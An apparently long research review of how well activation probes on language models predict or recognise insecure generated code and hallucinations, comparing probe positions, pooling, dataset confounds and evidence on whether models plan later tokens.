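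The typo study's set-up would suit this experiment well, because it produces many secure and insecure programs from almost identical prompts. For weak keys, researchers could line up the programs at the token before the key size and then move backwards one token at a time. Programs that use a different library may have no matching position, and leaving them out would change the sample. Programs with missing checks are even harder to line up, because the check could have gone in several places.

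## How clearly is a vulnerability recognised once it is written?

Recognition is often weak even once the program is finished, although reading all the code a security reviewer would see should make a probe's task easier than reading only the prompt. Probes are usually more accurate than the same model's own answer about the code, but on real C and C++ functions even a good probe is wrong about 40% of the time.

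The probe studies below all give the model finished code. Most use pairs that consist of a vulnerable function and its repaired version.

### Asking the model or reading its activations

Yu and colleagues trained the probes behind their steering method on SVEN, a dataset of such pairs covering nine weakness types. They also asked the models directly whether each piece of code was vulnerable, giving them a description of the weakness and four worked examples. Half the code was vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

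| Qwen2.5-Coder | Direct question | Probe, code alone | Probe, code after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| 7B | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| 14B | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The 14B model's 40% looks worse than guessing because 27% of its answers were unusable and counted as errors. Without them, it was right about 55% of the time. The test set probably had only ten programs per weakness type, about ninety in total, since the scores for individual types are all multiples of 10%. That would give a standard error of four or five percentage points, which is much smaller than the probes' lead. For the 14B model, accuracy averaged around 90% on the four types that are mostly in Python and just over 70% on the five in C.

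A probe has an advantage over asking the model directly, because its threshold for separating secure from vulnerable code is fitted to training examples, while the model answers using its own default threshold. When asked, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B flagged 99% of the vulnerable programs for SQL injection but at most 2% for each of the five vulnerability types in C.

Models often default to one answer whether or not the code is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, showing them each function before and after a security fix. Of these models, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have if the two answers were independent. GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable in 82% of pairs and classified both correctly in 11%.

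Ranking the two functions removes the need for a cut-off. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* applied this test to 147 publicly disclosed Python vulnerabilities, all of types missing from the training data. Across five models, the probe scored the vulnerable function higher in 61–67% of pairs. The model's written verdict was the same for both functions in 72–97% of pairs, so it could rarely rank them. The probability of "yes" did differ between the two functions, but it ranked them correctly only 34–58% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. So the default answer doesn't explain the whole gap between probing the model and asking it. The gap is smaller when the model reasons before answering, and the probe's lead is then statistically significant for only one of the five models.

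Lbath and Amini tested their detector, REVA, on PrimeVul, a dataset of paired C and C++ functions from real projects. REVA prompts the model with the function, a description of the likely threats, warnings from a static analyser and some surrounding code, then applies a probe to the model's activations. Its best accuracy with a single model was 60.0% on 435 test pairs, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the secure functions as vulnerable. When asked for a verdict on the same prompt, the models were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the probe.

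PrimeVul is hard for other methods too. VulTriage, a detector that uses several model calls to reason about each function, reached 59.2% with the same model and took about six minutes per function, versus about one second for REVA. Some functions are dangerous only because of how other code calls them, so the function alone may not show whether it is vulnerable. These results are also weak evidence of what a strong model can do with more time and access to a whole project, since such models have found previously unknown flaws in real software.

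### Ranking a pair and judging one program

A probe can rank pairs well and still be poor at judging a single program. The clearest example comes from *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026), which studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Its main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C functions from before and after real security fixes.

Subtracting the average activation for repaired functions from the average for vulnerable ones gives a direction. In 87–88% of test pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the repaired one. Averages for different groups of models were slightly lower, at 83–86%. But when a probe scored each function on its own, without comparing it to its partner, the AUC was 0.648 at best, and a small neural network did no better.

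An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose these are the positions of eight functions along the direction:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired version | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Vulnerable version | 22 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 48 | 72 | 82 | 92 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than the repaired one in seven of the eight pairs (87.5%), all but E. The AUC is 0.64. It compares every vulnerable function with every repaired one, including repaired versions of other functions, and the vulnerable function scores higher in 41 of the 64 comparisons. No single cut-off classifies more than 10 of the 16 programs correctly.

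The flaw usually adds 12 points to a function's score, but scores differ between functions by up to 70 points for reasons unrelated to security. A score of 52 is high for function D but would be low for function G. To interpret a score, you need to know roughly what a secure version of the same function would score.

Melo and colleagues call the pair result a relational signal, in contrast to an absolute label. The model doesn't have to store comparisons between programs to produce this result, because it reads each function separately and never sees the pair together. As in the example, an ordinary signal for the flaw, obscured by larger differences between functions, would be enough. The activations contain plenty of information about those other differences. A probe could tell two types of vulnerable code apart, such as buffer overflows and path traversal, with a median AUC of 0.877.

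REVA's results on PrimeVul are similar. With its best model, it labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and both incorrectly in 2.3%. In the other three quarters, it gave both versions the same label. So when REVA gave the two versions different labels, it was correct about nine times in ten.

A code reviewer can often compare a proposed change with the code it replaces. A model writing a new function has no repaired version to compare it with, so a warning during generation would require judging the function by itself, which is harder than comparing two versions. Sampling several programs for the same request would provide versions to compare, but the model would have to write them all.

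### Vulnerable code or unpatched code?

As with same-prompt pairs, any difference between the two functions must come from the first changed token or later, so the pair score is a clean test of recognition. However, the probe may be recognising other features that patches share, rather than danger.

Many patches add code. The secure tar function, for example, is several lines longer than the insecure one. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested a rule that always labels the shorter version vulnerable on 1,000 C and C++ pairs, and it was right in 87.5% of them. Their probes, trained on 67 versions of open models, were right in 76–83%. Word counts (TF-IDF, the text-only baseline described earlier) were right in 73%.

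To reduce the effect of length, Cichoń and Dmitruk then looked only at the 564 pairs whose two versions differed in length by less than 5%. The median probe still ranked 78% of these correctly, compared with 64% for the word counts. The activations seem to add some information beyond word counts here, although a stronger text-only baseline might narrow the gap. On the 125 pairs where the patch made the function shorter, the median probe fell to 55%, close to chance. They conclude that the signal tracks code that a patch adds.

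When the flaw is a missing check, responding to the code a fix adds could be a reasonable way to recognise it, since the check makes the function safe. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) reports a related pattern in attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. The paper compared how sharply each head focused on particular tokens in vulnerable and safe code. It found that the heads with the largest differences all focused more sharply on safe code, and it attributes the model's verdict of "vulnerable" to the absence of these safety patterns. A detector of this kind might work on the tar function but have trouble with a fix that deletes a dangerous feature or replaces `md5` with `sha256`.

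It is unclear how much this affects the 87–88% from Melo and colleagues. In their main dataset, the vulnerable functions are 20% longer on average, so any effect of length may run in the opposite direction. After they removed the effect of length, the best AUC for single functions was still between 0.64 and 0.66 for every model, but they give no figures for the pairs. They also acknowledge that their direction may partly reflect how code changes in general, rather than only how developers fix vulnerabilities. Comparing it with pairs from ordinary refactoring would help separate the two, but they found little suitable data for C.

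Two of their other results fit either explanation. A direction learned from one family of flaws ranked pairs from other families correctly 83.9% of the time on average. The models may represent danger in a general way, or security patches may look alike whatever they fix. The direction also ranked pairs about as well at layer 3 as at layer 23. The model has done little processing by layer 3, so some of the signal probably comes from simple features of the text.

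The same doubt applies to the probes in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. The paper sensibly avoided putting code from the same project in both the training and test sets, but it gives no length or text-only baseline to compare with its 61–67%.

### Which tokens carry the evidence?

A function has hundreds of token positions, each with its own activation vector, but a probe usually takes one vector as input. Researchers can use the last token's vector, average the vectors over all tokens, take the maximum of each vector component across tokens, or train the probe to weight some tokens more than others. This step is called pooling, and the choice of method can matter more than the choice of model.

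Melo and colleagues raised the AUC by 0.117 by averaging over all tokens instead of reading only the last one. Their best score was 0.648, which implies about 0.53 for the last token alone, barely better than guessing. Predicting what follows a closing bracket may not require the model to gather evidence about security at the last token, although that token can attend to the entire function and could in principle hold a summary of any flaw.

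*SAGE* (2026), a vulnerability detector, uses the last token precisely because averaging might smooth out a brief signal. The worry is reasonable, even if the last token is not always the best remedy. Suppose a flaw shifts the activation by two standard deviations at 5 tokens of a 200-token function, and the noise at different tokens is independent. Averaged over the function, the shift is only

5 × 2 / 200 = 0.05

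while the noise in the average is 1/√200, or about 0.07. The resulting AUC is 0.69. A probe that read only the five relevant tokens would be almost perfect.

Real activations are messier than this, but other results also suggest that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. REVA, for example, lost 4.2 percentage points by averaging. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, cross-validation compared averages, last tokens and two kinds of maximum. For all five models it selected a maximum, either over the whole function or over windows of 16 tokens. A maximum keeps a strong response in one place even if the rest of the function looks harmless.

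The text around the code also affects how well a probe recognises a vulnerability. Yu and colleagues read only the last token, and their probe on a 7B model improved from 68% to 79% when worked examples of vulnerable and secure code came before the program. The examples may have led the model to compute more about security by that token. A model writing code for an ordinary request has no such examples in its context, so a probe at one position during generation may find less than these scores suggest.

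The way researchers split the data also affects the result. When Melo and colleagues changed from ordinary random folds to folds that kept both versions of a function together, the AUC changed by 0.055 for last-token probes and 0.016 for averages. Their wording suggests that the scores rose. Leakage normally makes a probe look better than it is, but here it can lower the score because the two versions are nearly identical and have opposite labels. If the repaired version is in the training set, a probe that has partly memorised it will tend to call the vulnerable version secure.

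### Code supplied in the prompt

In most of these experiments the prompt contains the code, so a probe applied to activations from before the model writes anything may still be recognising a vulnerability that is already in the prompt.

Khatri's *Probing the prefill: Detecting code vulnerabilities via latent activations* (2026) appears to be a recognition study. Its title refers to detecting vulnerabilities by probing the prefill, the stage at which a model processes its prompt before generating anything. Lbath and Amini list the paper with Yu and colleagues, among probes that separate secure from insecure code on toy datasets. They list the typo study and Di Cicco's work separately, as probes that predict whether generated code will be insecure or incorrect.

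### Recognising flaws in generated programs

Pairs from security patches are an unusually hard test because the two versions may differ by a single line. Programs that a model writes independently for the same request tend to differ more. *SPLASH* tested recognition on such programs, but it used output probabilities rather than activations.

When a model's working attempts at a task included both secure and insecure programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reviewed them, and the method chose the one with the least audit pressure, the measure described earlier. The chosen program was secure 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. Within a task, audit pressure ranked insecure programs above secure ones with an AUC of 0.72.

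Asking the same reviewer whether a program was vulnerable, and comparing the probabilities of "yes", worked just as well, so direct questions can be useful. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the same model was right only a little more than half the time when given yes-or-no questions about single programs. *SPLASH*, by contrast, needed only a ranking of attempts at one task. Most of its tasks were in Python, and its programs probably differed by more than a patch.

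When choosing among its own programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B picked a secure one 76% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice. The 1.5B version did so 50% of the time, slightly worse than random. A model can therefore write a flaw that it cannot identify afterwards, even when given the whole program.

### Why these scores can't be compared with prompt scores

The gap between prompt-stage scores and recognition scores depends on which studies one compares, so it doesn't reliably measure how much clearer a vulnerability becomes once it is written. The typo study's mean AUC at the prompt was about 0.70, and Melo and colleagues' best AUC on finished code was 0.648, which would suggest that insecurity is easier to read before the code exists. But the probes in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on finished Python functions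 with familiar types of flaw, and comparing the typo study with those would suggest the opposite.

The experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Sternfeld and colleagues | Melo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | the model under study | software developers |
| What the probe reads | the prompt | the finished function |
| Source of the labels | tests of the generated program | security fixes by developers |
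| Data for one probe | around 2,000 versions of one request | functions from many projects |
| Share of vulnerable code | varies by task | half |

The range of tasks probably matters most. Each probe in the typo study covered a single request, while Melo and colleagues' probe covered unrelated functions that differed greatly from one another. In the numerical example, such differences lowered the AUC from near the pair score to 0.64.

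A probe's score also depends on how the dataset mixes secure and vulnerable code. A probe can score well on a mixture of model-written programs just by recognising risky tasks, but not on a paired dataset, where every function appears once as secure code and once as vulnerable code. If a probe scores lower on the paired dataset, the loss of this shortcut might be the only reason.

The labels also mean different things. The typo study groups broken code with insecure code, whereas both versions of a patched function usually come from working software. A developer's commit may also change lines unrelated to the vulnerability.

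A fair comparison would use the same programs, labels and data split, and change only the position of the probe, as Campos and colleagues did for correctness. For security, the programs from the typo study would be a good first test. Researchers could train one probe on the last token of the prompt and another on the code, then test both on typos at positions left out of both probes' training data. The difference in AUC would measure how much more readable the outcome becomes once the model has written the program.

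## What does research on predicting hallucination suggest?

A hallucination is a fluent false statement, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. Hallucination researchers have compared probes at several positions, using the same answers and labels, a comparison that is missing for insecure code. Probes that read the prompt usually do clearly better than chance, and probes that read the answer usually do better still.

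### Risk before the first word

In an early and unusually broad test, reported in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Llama2-7B respond to queries from 15 kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and translation. A small neural network used the activation at the last token of each query to predict whether the response would be a hallucination. Its accuracy averaged 84.32%, with 77% for translation and 96% for converting numbers.

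The labels probably made prediction easier. Three automatic measures compared each response with a reference answer or the source text. A response was labelled faithful if all three were favourable and a hallucination if all three were unfavourable. Responses with mixed results got no label under this rule, so the network's data seem to have included only clear cases.

The network may also have relied on features of particular tasks. After training on translation, it was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering. When Ji and colleagues used the activations of a different model, Mistral-7B, to predict Llama2's hallucinations, accuracy on four tasks fell by less than four percentage points. Much of the signal was therefore also present in the activations of another model that read the same query.

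Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predicted something slightly different, namely how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. They measured this variation in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers give the same year for the opening of a bridge, H is 0. If five give one year, three another and two a third, H is about 1.03. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

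Linear probes applied near the end of the answer separated high from low entropy with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes applied at the last prompt token did only slightly worse. This is expected because the entropy describes the range of answers the model might give to a prompt, rather than any single answer.

Some of the high scores may come from a shortcut. Kossen and colleagues suspect that, on a set of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama-2-7B mostly recognised yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers. In a more convincing test, they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although its training data had no such passages. This probe read the end of the answer, but the same test would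 work with one that reads the prompt. For code, a researcher could add a warning about malicious archives to the request and check whether the probe's risk estimate falls along with the share of insecure programs.

Entropy itself would be a poor target for a security probe, because a model that omits the path check in all ten tar functions has an entropy of 0 over secure and insecure outputs, the same as a model that always includes it.

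### The signal peaks at the answer

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, compared activations after a question with activations after a right or wrong answer that the researchers supplied. In Llama 2 models, the final activation shifted more after a right answer than after a wrong one. Because the models did not write the answers, this result shows recognition, and differences in wording could explain part of it.

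Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models write freely and then probed every position, from the end of the question to the end of the response. They paid special attention to the "exact answer" tokens, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. These are the AUCs for two instruction-tuned models on trivia, on deciding whom a pronoun refers to, and on maths:

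| Model and task | End of question | Last token of response | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The signal was fairly strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the answer and rose again slightly towards the end. Orgad and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all of their ten datasets and four models. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

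The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.95 on maths. More likely, the models had not yet computed the answer by the end of the question.

The peak came at the last token of the exact answer, which beat both the first token of the answer and the token just before it. The model had already written the answer by then, so the peak is not an early warning either but recognition, like a low security score at `md5`. Finding the exact answer also took a second language model that read the whole response. A method in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses less compute by reading the end of the first sentence, where models often give the answer, and it does better than reading the last token of the response.

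Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the signal could separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which a probe on the prompt cannot do. They sampled 30 answers per question and chose the one their probe rated most likely to be correct. In some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of choosing. So the signal at the answer reflects more than the question's difficulty.

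### The same answers, before and after

The newest direct comparison is Singh's *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (September 2026). Singh asked three models questions about a text in the prompt, then probed the last prompt token and the last answer token for each response. On about 1,190 English questions, the AUC rose between the two tokens from 0.77 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.77 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Mistral-7B.

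Part of this increase may come from how Singh labelled the answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if its word overlap with a short reference answer gave an F1 below 0.5. A correct three-word answer within a twelve-word sentence has an F1 of only 0.4, so it would be labelled a hallucination. A probe at the end of the response could therefore score higher by detecting long answers, whether or not they were false.

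The scores on Hindi questions were much higher, at 0.95 to 0.97 before the answer and 0.97 to 0.99 after it, but they are less reliable. Mistral, for example, gave faithful answers to only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, compared the two stages on three sets of questions and five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their best kind of probe learns which tokens to weight most. These are its average AUCs over the five models:

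| Questions | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions (from web searches) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that reading the answer helps more as answers become longer and more complex. Complexity seems a better explanation than length, since all three datasets have short answers. On HotpotQA, the model has to find one fact before it can look for the next, so the prompt activation may not yet contain the result. Question length was the only baseline that used text alone. It scored between 0.50 and 0.60, so word counts might explain some of the signal at the prompt.

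Their labelling method would suit code well. For each prompt they sampled ten answers and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, which estimates the starting risk p₀ with a standard error of at most about 0.16. Even so, on SQuAD, training on this share instead of one right-or-wrong label per prompt raised the average AUC before the answer from 0.75 to 0.78. After the answer, it helped some models and slightly hurt others. That makes sense if a probe on the prompt estimates the risk of a wrong answer, while a probe on the answer classifies that particular answer.

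The type of probe can matter more than whether it is used before or after the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, the best probe on the prompt scored 0.80, while an ordinary linear probe on the answer scored 0.69. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found something similar by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input and training them together with the probe. This probe, used before the answer, beat an ordinary linear probe used after the answer in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset.

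However, the inserted vectors change the model's activations. The result shows that the model can better estimate its own errors from the question when its input includes these vectors, but not that the estimate was present in the activations during ordinary writing. A fair comparison of positions therefore also needs the same kind of probe at each one.

### Stages inside the network

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's work into three stages: understanding (the attention part of the network), query (the hidden states) and generation (the scores for the next token). The model goes through all three at every token, so they are not a timeline from prompt to answer.

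For Llama-2-7B, the best measure from each stage classified responses with these accuracies:

| Stage | General factual test (HaluEval) | News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Query | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Generation | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The best attention measure was the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier text. It worked especially well on summaries, where a model may invent details if too little of its attention goes to the article. The next-token scores did worst, just as a model's uncertainty was a poor predictor of insecure code.

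Wang and colleagues tested positions separately, using all their measures together. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy was only 0.51 to 0.53 at the first and last tokens of the response. When they checked every window of four tokens and flagged the response if any window looked suspicious, accuracy rose to 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.85 on the summaries. This fits the idea that the evidence is in a few places. The near-chance result for the last token conflicts with Orgad and colleagues, who found AUCs of 0.71 to 0.86 there. Orgad and colleagues' figures are more convincing because they cover a wider range of models and datasets.

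### Long answers with many claims

A long answer can contain dozens of names, dates and references, some real and some invented, so one label for the whole text is not very useful. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date or citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50.

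On long factual answers, linear probes reached an AUC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for the best measures of the models' uncertainty. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the probes detected 59% and 65% of invented ones.

These figures measure detection during writing, but not necessarily before the error. Obeso and colleagues give each entity the highest score of any token in it, so an invented name counts as detected even if only its last token stands out. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) penalises early warnings. It compares the flagged tokens with the hallucinated ones, so a flag one token before a false date counts as a false alarm. If a security study used this scoring to look for early signs of insecure code, it would count those signs as false alarms too.

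Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers did not transfer well to long ones. These probes stayed about 0.10 behind probes trained on long answers, however much short-answer data the researchers added. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. If code behaves similarly, a probe trained on ten-line functions, as most in this field are, may do noticeably worse on a whole file.

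They also tried stopping the model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Using a similar threshold for code could stop the model from finishing many safe programs.

The probes also worked on text from other models. In a test of five models, using probes that slightly modify the network, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best detector for a given model's answers was usually the largest one, even when a different model had written the answers. This suggests that any capable model processing the text could pick up much of what these probes detect.

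### Are the two signals related?

Wendlinger and colleagues compared a hallucination direction with their security direction, which they built from choices between secure and insecure code. The two were weakly opposed, with cosine similarities between −0.13 and −0.31. Two random directions would usually overlap less, but even at −0.31, the hallucination direction accounts for about 10% of the security direction (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

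A hallucination probe would therefore be a poor detector of insecure code. Hallucination probes also often fail on questions unlike those they were trained on. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two datasets and tested them on a third, the AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.57. Orgad and colleagues found that probes applied to a new task rarely did better than the model's own output probabilities.

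The cosine similarity between the two directions doesn't show when either becomes readable, because unrelated directions could become readable at the same token and similar ones at different points. Any conclusion about timing has to come from how the two kinds of error arise.

### Missing facts and known flaws

A model may hallucinate because it never learned a fact. If a question names an obscure person, the name is already in the prompt, so a probe can detect that the name is unfamiliar before the answer begins. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in a model's activations that represent whether it recognises a person or thing. That work also showed that these directions affect whether the model answers or declines. Ji and colleagues trained a probe that distinguished headlines from before and after Llama2's release with 80% accuracy.

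Models often write insecure code even when they know about the flaw. A capable model can usually describe path traversal when asked, and a request to unpack an archive contains nothing unfamiliar to it. Unfamiliarity should therefore be a weaker early signal for insecure code than for hallucination. A probe on the prompt can still detect a risky task, but a flaw that appears in only some attempts should become readable later, near the choice that causes it.

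The comparison with hallucination works better when the model lacks relevant information. A small model may not have learned about the flaw, and any model may lack information about a library that changed after its training. In those cases the prompt might reveal the gap, for instance by mentioning an unfamiliar version.

Hallucinations don't always come from missing facts either. Some of the wrong answers that Orgad and colleagues studied came from models that also gave the right answer in other attempts. These errors are probably the closest match to insecure code, and the probe distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones at the answer tokens.

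The same researchers sorted questions by how the model behaved over 30 attempts, and trained probes to identify each type. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The *SPLASH* results suggest that most insecure programs are consistent errors of this second type, so an early signal that depends on the model's uncertainty would miss many of them.

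Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied where the evidence at the answer tokens comes from. They blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to everything after them, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed in some cases, but in others it stayed the same, and even deleting the question made little difference, so the evidence was in the answer itself. The cases where the prediction changed involved more well-known facts, and the others involved more obscure ones.

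This experiment could be useful for code. A call that hashes a password with MD5 looks unsafe even without the request, so a probe should detect it from the code alone. Whether `tar.extractall(root)` is dangerous depends partly on who supplied the archive, which may be mentioned only in the request. If blocking the request changed a probe's output for the tar call but not for the MD5 call, detecting the two flaws would depend on different evidence. Only the evidence from the request could be readable before the model writes any code.

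### One answer, many choices

A trivia answer usually contains one fact that can be wrong, while a program may contain many choices that affect its security, in different places.

Suppose a program involves five such choices, and the model gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The risk at the prompt is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If the model makes the first choice safely, the risk falls from 0.41 to 0.34, then to 0.27, 0.19 and 0.10 after the next three safe choices. If it gets the third choice wrong, the risk jumps from 0.27 to nearly 1. A probe on the prompt could estimate the initial 0.41 correctly, but it couldn't show which choice would go wrong. For long programs, insecurity should therefore become readable one flaw at a time, and a single label for the whole program would hide this. Labelling each flaw separately, as Obeso and colleagues did with names and dates,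 would let researchers measure when each one becomes readable.

Some flaws also have no equivalent of an exact answer token. A weak algorithm has a close one, since `md5` is as easy to locate as "Hartford", and a probe should respond most strongly just after the model writes it. A missing check is more like the errors that Obeso and colleagues say their method can miss, where every name in a sentence is real but the stated relationship between them is false, so no single token is wrong. The signal for a missing check may build up gradually as the model passes the places where a check could have gone, and it may be clearest at the dangerous call.

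## Would early prediction show that the model plans the vulnerability?

Suppose a probe on the last prompt token correctly predicts that a model's tar function will have no path check. This could have four explanations, and only the last is that the model plans the vulnerability. The signal could mark a risky task, and rise for every request to unpack an archive. It could represent what code this model will write, but play no part in writing it. It could be part of a plan for the function's structure, such as opening the archive and extracting everything, that happens to include no check. Or it could be part of an intention to write a flaw, meaning that the model selects the code because it is insecure.

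| Explanation | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky task | A text-only baseline does just as well, and the score hardly varies between requests for the same task | The score separates secure from insecure outcomes within a task, and does so better than the text |
| Unused forecast | The score beats the text-only baseline, but changing the activations behind it leaves the code as it was | Changing those activations changes the code in the predicted direction |
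| Plan for the structure | Changing the activations adds or removes the check and the lines leading up to it, and the signal is the same where a missing check does no harm | Changing the activations doesn't affect the structure, or the signal disappears where a missing check does no harm |
| Intention | The code follows the danger: if the usual version becomes safe, the model writes something else that is insecure | The model writes the same code whether or not it is dangerous |

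To distinguish between a forecast, a plan and an intention, researchers need experiments that change the activations, or that change what is dangerous while keeping the task the same. A more accurate probe would not be enough, because all three predict the code equally well.

### Preparing for later tokens or leaving traces

An early activation can contain information about later code for two reasons, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will be useful later. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and that information is also useful later.

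The secure and insecure tar functions both begin with `import os` and stay identical until the line after `with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:`. The first line therefore doesn't depend on whether a loop over the archive's members will follow. If the model already computes at the end of the prompt whether that loop will follow, it is pre-caching. But the model might only represent the request as calling for a quick script, which helps it predict an import instead of a long comment as the first line. Quick scripts also tend to lack checks, so a probe could predict the missing check from this breadcrumb even though the model has computed nothing about checks.

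Models can learn to pre-cache because later positions read earlier activations through attention, so during training an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues trained models in which an error at one position could adjust only the computation at that position, and they call these models myopic. The gap between an ordinary model and a myopic one measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

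They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers and sometimes has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once but can easily compute one at each position and store it. In one version of the task, an ordinary two-layer model had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model computed each sine at the position of its number, before it was needed for an answer.

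Ordinary text gave a very different result. For GPT-2, a small early language model, the average loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. (The loss is −log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token.) A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, all far smaller than today's leading code models.

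A newer result also favours breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested which features of the model Gemma 2 help predict tokens up to five positions further ahead. A feature is a component of the activations that ideally responds to one concept. The pre-cached features helped less than those that directly help predict the next token.

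Neither mechanism is the same as a plan. The stored sines are inputs to a later sum, not a goal the model works towards. A breadcrumb can still influence the code, because later positions can read it. The two hypotheses explain why the information is there, but only an intervention can show what effect it has.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a poem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems. The new line ended with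 the injected word 70% of the time, and the model often rebuilt the whole line to lead up to it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write words that prepare for that word (backward planning). The simplest example is a sentence about someone who handles financial records, where the model must represent "accountant" before it writes the article in order to choose "an" over "a".

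The experiments used models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest ones always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Setting the features for the coming noun to zero made models that had chosen "an" correctly worse at these cases. Where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely.

Rhymes were harder for the Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and got the larger models to produce a chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme fitted the new ending no better than the original words did, so the models were planning forward but, with few exceptions, not backward. *What's the plan?* (2026), which covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, is more positive and reports that steering altered both forward and backward planning.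 However, steering only shows that a model can write towards a word when its activations are changed, not that it does so without intervention.

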